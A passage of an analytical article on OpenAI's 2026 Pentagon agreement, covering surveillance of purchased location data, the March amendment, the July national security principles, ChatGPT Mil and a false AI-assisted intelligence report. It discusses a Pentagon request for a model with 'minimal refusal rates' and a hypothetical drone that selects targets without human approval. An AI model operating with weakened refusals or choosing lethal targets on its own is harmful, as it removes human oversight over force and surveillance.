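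The Pentagon disagrees and has acted on its view. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged buying databases of smartphone locations, including those of Americans, without a warrant. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government needs a warrant to get a person's location records from a phone company, but the agency's lawyers decided that the ruling did not cover purchased data. US Special Operations Command bought location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. A declassified 2022 intelligence report also describes such purchases by the Pentagon. Senator Ron Wyden, who exposed several of the programs, told The Intercept for *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that anyone who denies such purchases happen "simply doesn't know what they're talking about".

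Mulligan wrote that the Pentagon has no authority to make these purchases, which is false as an account of how the Pentagon operates. It would have been more defensible to say that its authority is disputed. According to Laperruque (2026), a surveillance specialist, in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, no independent court has ruled on whether the purchases are legal.

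OpenAI's other answers that weekend are inconsistent with hers. A spokesperson told Axios that the military may use publicly available information when an authorized national security mission calls for it (*OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*). Mulligan herself wrote, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets," and said that the contract's prohibition on mass domestic surveillance would still apply. That answer is more candid, but it depends on what counts as mass surveillance, which US law does not define.

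### The March amendment

In response to the criticism, Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract, and on Monday, March 2, OpenAI published two new provisions. The first prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language.

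To see how much this changed, suppose an analyst at a military command wants an OpenAI model to search a database of a million Americans' phone locations. The government bought the data from a broker.

The February text probably allows the search. It restricts the handling of "private information" and prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of it. The Pentagon can argue that openly sold data is not private or, failing that, that a search limited to one city and one week is constrained. If the search counted as an intelligence activity, the analyst would need a defined foreign intelligence purpose, but a suspected link to a foreign group could supply one. The February text would more clearly forbid open-ended monitoring of Americans' private messages.

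On any ordinary reading, the March text now forbids an analyst from asking the model to follow one named American's phone for a month, because that is deliberate tracking with purchased data. But if the analyst searched for a foreign suspect's phone, the model would process many Americans' records along the way, and the Pentagon could say that it did so incidentally, without intending to watch them. Laperruque warns that the government generally defends its surveillance of Americans this way. Even if only 1% of the prayer app's users were American, the military would have bought the locations of nearly a million Americans.

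A request to list everyone who visited a particular mosque last Friday falls between those two and is harder to judge. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, imagined how a Pentagon lawyer might defend it, in comments that thezvi reproduces. The lawyer could argue that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the contract names, defines surveillance in terms of acquiring communications, so searching data the government already owns would not count. The lawyer could also argue that tracking and monitoring suggest ongoing activity, while this is a single search. The best reply is that the amendment covers the "use" of purchased data as well as its "procurement", and "use" would be close to meaningless if it did not include searching. A court might well agree, but it would probably never hear the case, because the people in the database would not know about the search.

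The answer also depends on where the analyst works. At the Defense Intelligence Agency, it should be no to all three requests until OpenAI signs a new agreement. But the published text does not specify what happens on a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, or whether an intelligence agency could ask someone elsewhere in the Pentagon to run the search. The safety stack might catch some of these requests, but purchased location data often identifies phones by advertising codes, and a classifier may not be able to tell which belong to Americans.

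The amendment is still an improvement. Bullock called it significant, and Carson said it would go beyond current law by restricting intelligence work with commercial data, if the Pentagon carried it out in good faith. The amendment did not address autonomous weapons.

### The full contract and the NSA

Mulligan had promised critics a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the relevant terms. On March 3, she told one of them on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing the whole contract because the contract covers a classified system. Bullock was not surprised by this in a defense contract, and noted that Anthropic had not published its own.

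Mulligan has a point about obligation, since a stranger on X has no right to see a classified contract. But OpenAI asked the public to believe that its terms were stronger than a rival's, and its evidence was a set of clauses it had chosen to publish. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would clear up the doubts. Publishing just the clause that gives OpenAI control of the safety stack, if the government permits, would also help a good deal, because so much of Mulligan's defense depends on it.

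Mulligan's statements about the NSA changed less than they first appear to. On Saturday she wrote that the contract "does not apply to NSA", although the agency is part of the Pentagon. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* that she also told an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, that the contract excluded intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that covers most spying and covert action. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that this narrows the deal without solving the problem. The Defense Intelligence Agency also works under Title 10, which governs the military, and could analyze purchased data under that authority. The March statement that excluded intelligence agencies as a group partly addressed his objection.

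On Tuesday she added that she would like to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place". This is compatible with the exclusion, which OpenAI had said would last only until a new agreement. She did not say what those safeguards would be. Carson doubted that the exclusion was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence analysis during the war with Iran. He has an interest in the dispute because he co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds. Rozenshtein thought such an exclusion belonged in the contract and not in a social media post.

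### For and against the deal

The best argument for the agreement is that the government, rather than AI companies, should decide what is legal and proper. Altman said he was "terrified" of AI companies behaving as though they had "more power than the government". Mulligan wanted to leave questions of legality and propriety to the democratic process, with OpenAI controlling how its models are built. Jeremy Lewin, a senior administration official, argued that terms based on existing law leave hard questions to the political system, while a company's own terms leave them to its chief executive.

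This argument is persuasive against a company switching off a model in the middle of a lawful operation, but much weaker as a reason to accept every lawful use in advance. A supplier that refuses a job does not take power from voters, who can still have their government buy elsewhere or change the law. Nor had voters or Congress clearly chosen to let the military search purchased data on Americans. The executive branch had concluded on its own that the military could, and it has never published its legal reasoning. Barak, who defended the deal, wrote that neither OpenAI's contract nor Anthropic's was good enough and that the country needed legislation. Amodei also said this was ultimately a job for Congress.

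OpenAI also said it wanted to calm the dispute. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it publicly opposed the supply-chain designation. These were meaningful requests to make of a new customer that was angry with a rival. Altman may have wanted a truce, but he made one less likely, because Michael had less reason to compromise with Anthropic when OpenAI was ready to sign. The Pentagon went ahead with the designation despite OpenAI's opposition.

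Some of the criticism came from OpenAI employees. Leo Gao, who works on alignment, called the restrictions in the February text "window dressing" around "all lawful use". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics and hardware work, resigned on March 7. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security. But she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026). She called the issue a governance concern "first and foremost".

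OpenAI answered that the agreement made its red lines clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". That wording is simpler and stricter than the clauses OpenAI had published, and the reply does not address her complaint about haste. Altman had already largely agreed with that complaint, telling staff on March 2 that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The amendment also supports her complaint, because OpenAI got better surveillance terms from the Pentagon within three days of announcing the deal and could have asked for them first.

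## Military use and its limits since March 2026

After the March amendment, OpenAI's public limits on military work were three short red lines, a usage policy and a few contract clauses. On July 8, 2026, the company published *OpenAI Principles for National Security Partnerships*, a set of rules for all its national security and law enforcement customers, including the Pentagon. The principles explain far more than the red lines did, and they are more permissive on autonomous weapons.

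### The July principles

OpenAI explained the timing in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), saying it was expanding its work on cyber defense and biosecurity and had agreed to cyber defense partnerships with Australia, Japan, Germany and several others the previous month. David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, helped run the drafting and gave his independent judgment, but OpenAI did not say what he concluded.

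OpenAI's main argument is that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. It says these institutions need access to powerful models both to defend their countries and to learn how to govern the technology. OpenAI would leave hard choices about force and privacy to governments that answer to their public and follow the law. Altman and Mulligan argued much the same in February, and the argument is still weakest for classified work, because voters cannot see what they are supposed to judge. OpenAI's answer is that it should not deploy powerful systems where nobody suitable can oversee them. In August it added an initiative, *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, to give oversight bodies tools, training and expertise. Many of them could use the help, but they will need to rely on someone other than OpenAI to find out whether its own safeguards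 work.

OpenAI puts the United States first among partners because it is the company's home jurisdiction, and U.S. allies second. Being an ally is not enough by itself, because OpenAI will also consider democratic governance, human rights and the strength of a country's oversight. However, it says strategic interests "may matter" for partners that are not fully democratic, and it does not name any country that would fail these criteria. It may narrow or end a partnership after "sustained or systemic misalignment", a term it does not define.

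Four kinds of use are excluded: mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, the use of force without such judgment, and evading the law or oversight. The surveillance rule covers more people than the March amendment because it protects everyone within a government's jurisdiction, not only "U.S. persons". But it is narrower in what it prohibits, which is "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, and it does not mention purchased data. A list of everyone who visited a mosque would clearly break the rule only if officials inferred people's religion and used it to disadvantage them, or compiled the list without authority or limits.

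OpenAI says appropriate human judgment over the use of force requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions for using a system, including the type of target, the area and the duration. It does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action". OpenAI allows targeting in principle, but gives "heightened scrutiny" to systems that automate substantial parts of it. Reviewers consider how close the system is to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively.

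The principles also do not rule out offensive operations. OpenAI argues that the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context, which is true of most military technology. But in 2024 its executives reassured employees about the Anduril partnership by saying it covered only defensive systems. The principles also do not repeat the October 2024 statement's ban on using OpenAI's technology to develop weapons or harm people.

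OpenAI expects its decisions to build up "case law", as in a common law system. This is a sensible way to write rules for a technology that changes every few months. Common law also depends on judges publishing their reasons, so that others can criticize them and appeal. OpenAI promises to share its precedents "with the company", as far as law and security permit, but not to publish them. If each approval makes the next one easier, employees may therefore be able to object, but outsiders will not see this.

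The principles have drawn little public reaction. Joe Larson, who leads OpenAI's government sales, has cited them as a safeguard, and there is no known detailed assessment from an outside critic or supporter. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the principles bar the military from using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. That wording comes from OpenAI's description of its February contract, and the principles do not flatly ban this use.

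The standard they do contain is close to the Pentagon's own. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, had endorsed it in April, when she said analysts and service members would need training to keep applying what the Pentagon calls appropriate human judgment. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026), she also said that AI could revolutionize the targeting cycle and that no language model was yet foolproof.

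### A drone that chooses its own targets

Suppose an Army officer orders a drone to attack armored vehicles within a ten-kilometer square for the next two hours. After launch, the drone finds a tank, identifies it as a target covered by the order and fires without human approval. Under Pentagon policy, this drone would be an autonomous weapon because it selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

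The February red line, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", would on its ordinary meaning stop OpenAI from supplying the model that makes these choices. The contract clause was already weaker, since it applies only where a law or policy requires human control.

The July principles would probably allow the drone. The officer has decided the target type, area and duration, which are the conditions OpenAI lists, and nobody has to approve each shot. OpenAI would still have to review whether the drone reliably recognizes tanks and whether the officer can call it back.

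The order could instead be to attack armed men in a crowded city for a week. The officer has again set all three conditions, but cannot foresee whom the drone will meet, and a camera may be unable to tell a fighter from a police officer. OpenAI requires human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", so it should refuse such a proposal. Many real proposals would fall between this case and the tank example, and the principles set no maximum area or duration.

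OpenAI says its February restrictions are "consistent with" the principles. They are, in that a contract can forbid more than a company's general rules do, but a future contract could permit the tank drone without breaking the principles. OpenAI might reply that the officer directs the drone and the model only carries out the order. If so, the red line always prohibited much less than most people would have understood from it in February.

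The February contract also allows only cloud deployment, a limit that the principles do not mention. Altman had told staff that autonomous offensive weapons were "unsuited to cloud deployments", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). The tank drone would need a model on board to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, and the contract rules that out. The contract does not stop a model in a data center from searching satellite images for tanks before launch, which is also part of targeting. As critics of the deal had noted, the cloud limit does not prevent remote control over a working radio link either.

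OpenAI and the Pentagon could also agree to drop the cloud limit later. OpenAI has made an exception before, when it put the weights of o3 on a government supercomputer at Los Alamos.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

Much of Mulligan's defense of the February deal depended on the safety stack, including a model's trained refusals. In September 2026, The Intercept published a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The heavily redacted document, labeled P00003, expands the 2025 prototype contract. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

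OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording before the two sides completed the contract. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that someone had confused the released files with the signed contract.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the files it received was marked as a draft, though agencies do sometimes release the wrong file. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The two accounts still conflicted on September 14, when IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Demanded OpenAI Build AI That 'Rarely Says No' to Military Orders* (2026) appeared,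 and there has been no known resolution since.

Even if the phrase were in the signed contract, it would not prove that OpenAI had given up its red lines. A model trained for the public may refuse ordinary military questions, such as how much explosive a bunker can withstand. A military version could answer those and still refuse to track Americans. But "minimal" does not specify which refusals must stay. The document also predates the classified agreement by three weeks, so it cannot show what that agreement contains. Still, by OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, which makes OpenAI's control of the safety stack more important.

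The dispute shows how little outsiders can check. Even with a lawsuit, a request limited to final contracts and access to a government lawyer, The Intercept could not establish what the parties had signed. Publishing the signed clause would settle that question, but it would not show how often the model refuses prohibited requests. An independent tester with a security clearance could measure this by giving the same prohibited requests to the public and military versions and publishing the share that each refuses. No test of this kind is known to have been run on OpenAI's military models.

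### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

OpenAI's most visible military product, ChatGPT Mil, is for office work. When OpenAI announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the platform had passed one million users in two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In June, OpenAI expected to launch in early July, as Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. ChatGPT Mil launched on August 31, almost seven months after the announcement.

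The platform is accredited at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon cloud security standard, Military Times (2026) reported. This lets it handle controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but still needs protection. A former defense official described the process as "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Engineers have to find computing power, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate users' requests. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds the separate environment. The NSA then looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could escape. OpenAI says data on the platform stays within the government environment and does not train its public models.

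The launch is a useful test of Mulligan's complaint that the government adopts AI too slowly. Approval was slow, but much of the time went to security checks that would be reckless to skip. Once a tool was available, people tried it quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the Pentagon's workforce, 1.7 million people, had used GenAI.mil by the time ChatGPT arrived. Many of them may have opened it only once.

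OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov they did not want to use the platform's models for combat. An OpenAI official suggested using them for disaster planning, reconciling supply and maintenance updates, and drafting transportation requirements. In ruling out combat, the officials were stating an intention, since OpenAI's February announcement had said the safeguards support "all lawful uses".

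Much less is public about the classified networks. In May, the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, to deploy AI on its classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Anthropic was not among them. Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense (2026), which noted that the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon is known to have announced since then that models are running under the February agreement. Accreditation for unclassified work does not cover secret data, so the August launch is little evidence of progress on the classified networks.

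### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) of CNN revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

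Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the mistake "almost started a war" (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. Neither account names the chatbot or its maker, so the incident is not evidence about OpenAI's models in particular.

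It is still a hard case for any rule based on human judgment. People made every decision, from asking the question to launching the aircraft, but the familiar format hid how weak the evidence was. OpenAI recognizes part of this problem in its principles, which warn that human reviewers "may defer to system outputs". But the principles' heightened scrutiny is for systems that perform targeting functions, and a chatbot that summarizes intelligence might not qualify. A simple improvement would be to label AI-generated findings in every report and link them to the original evidence, so that the next reader knows what to check. CNN found that the military had no single standard for verifying such information.

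### The team around Mulligan

Mulligan is now one of several former senior officials at OpenAI. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once directed the NSA, joined the board in June 2024. Baker was acting under secretary of defense for policy. Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategic initiatives, was deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast. These former officials know how the Pentagon works and which of its promises to trust. They may also share its assumptions, including about what counts as appropriate human judgment.

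OpenAI approached Sarah Yager shortly after the February agreement, and in June she became its first human rights and responsible deployment lead. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* that she told a conference in October that what the military might do with AI in targeting "keeps me up at night". Yager had at first suspected that the company wanted her for its image. Since joining, she has brought in international experts to test how models answer questions about high-stakes situations and the laws of war, and engineers have changed the models in response. She therefore has real influence over the product, but it is not publicly known whether she can stop a contract.

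The most contested hire is Dan Driscoll, who became senior counselor for national security modernization in November, two months after he resigned as Army secretary. He had reportedly clashed with Hegseth. As secretary, Driscoll pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, which helps companies like OpenAI. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, thought the appointment could raise conflict-of-interest concerns and saw it as part of a trend of hiring senior officials to win government business.

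Driscoll did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment. In OpenAI's announcement, he said he was joining to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly. OpenAI says he will focus particularly on allies, which could keep him at some distance from his old department. He will also teach its teams what national security institutions need, and his recent inside knowledge of the Army is valuable for that. There is no evidence that Driscoll favored OpenAI while in office, but officials who expect such jobs may go easier on a supplier. A company can reduce that risk by waiting longer before hiring them.

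Mulligan has said little in public since March. She joined a panel at George Mason University on AI guardrails and the government's authority over military use, with speakers from Palantir and two policy groups. The National Security Institute's *AI on the Battlefield* gives no date for the panel, but it refers to recent developments involving AI in classified settings, which suggests 2026. There is no known record of her remarks. The institute lists her as OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, and no known report says she has left the post. She has made no known public comment on the July principles, the "minimal refusal rates" document or the launch of ChatGPT Mil.
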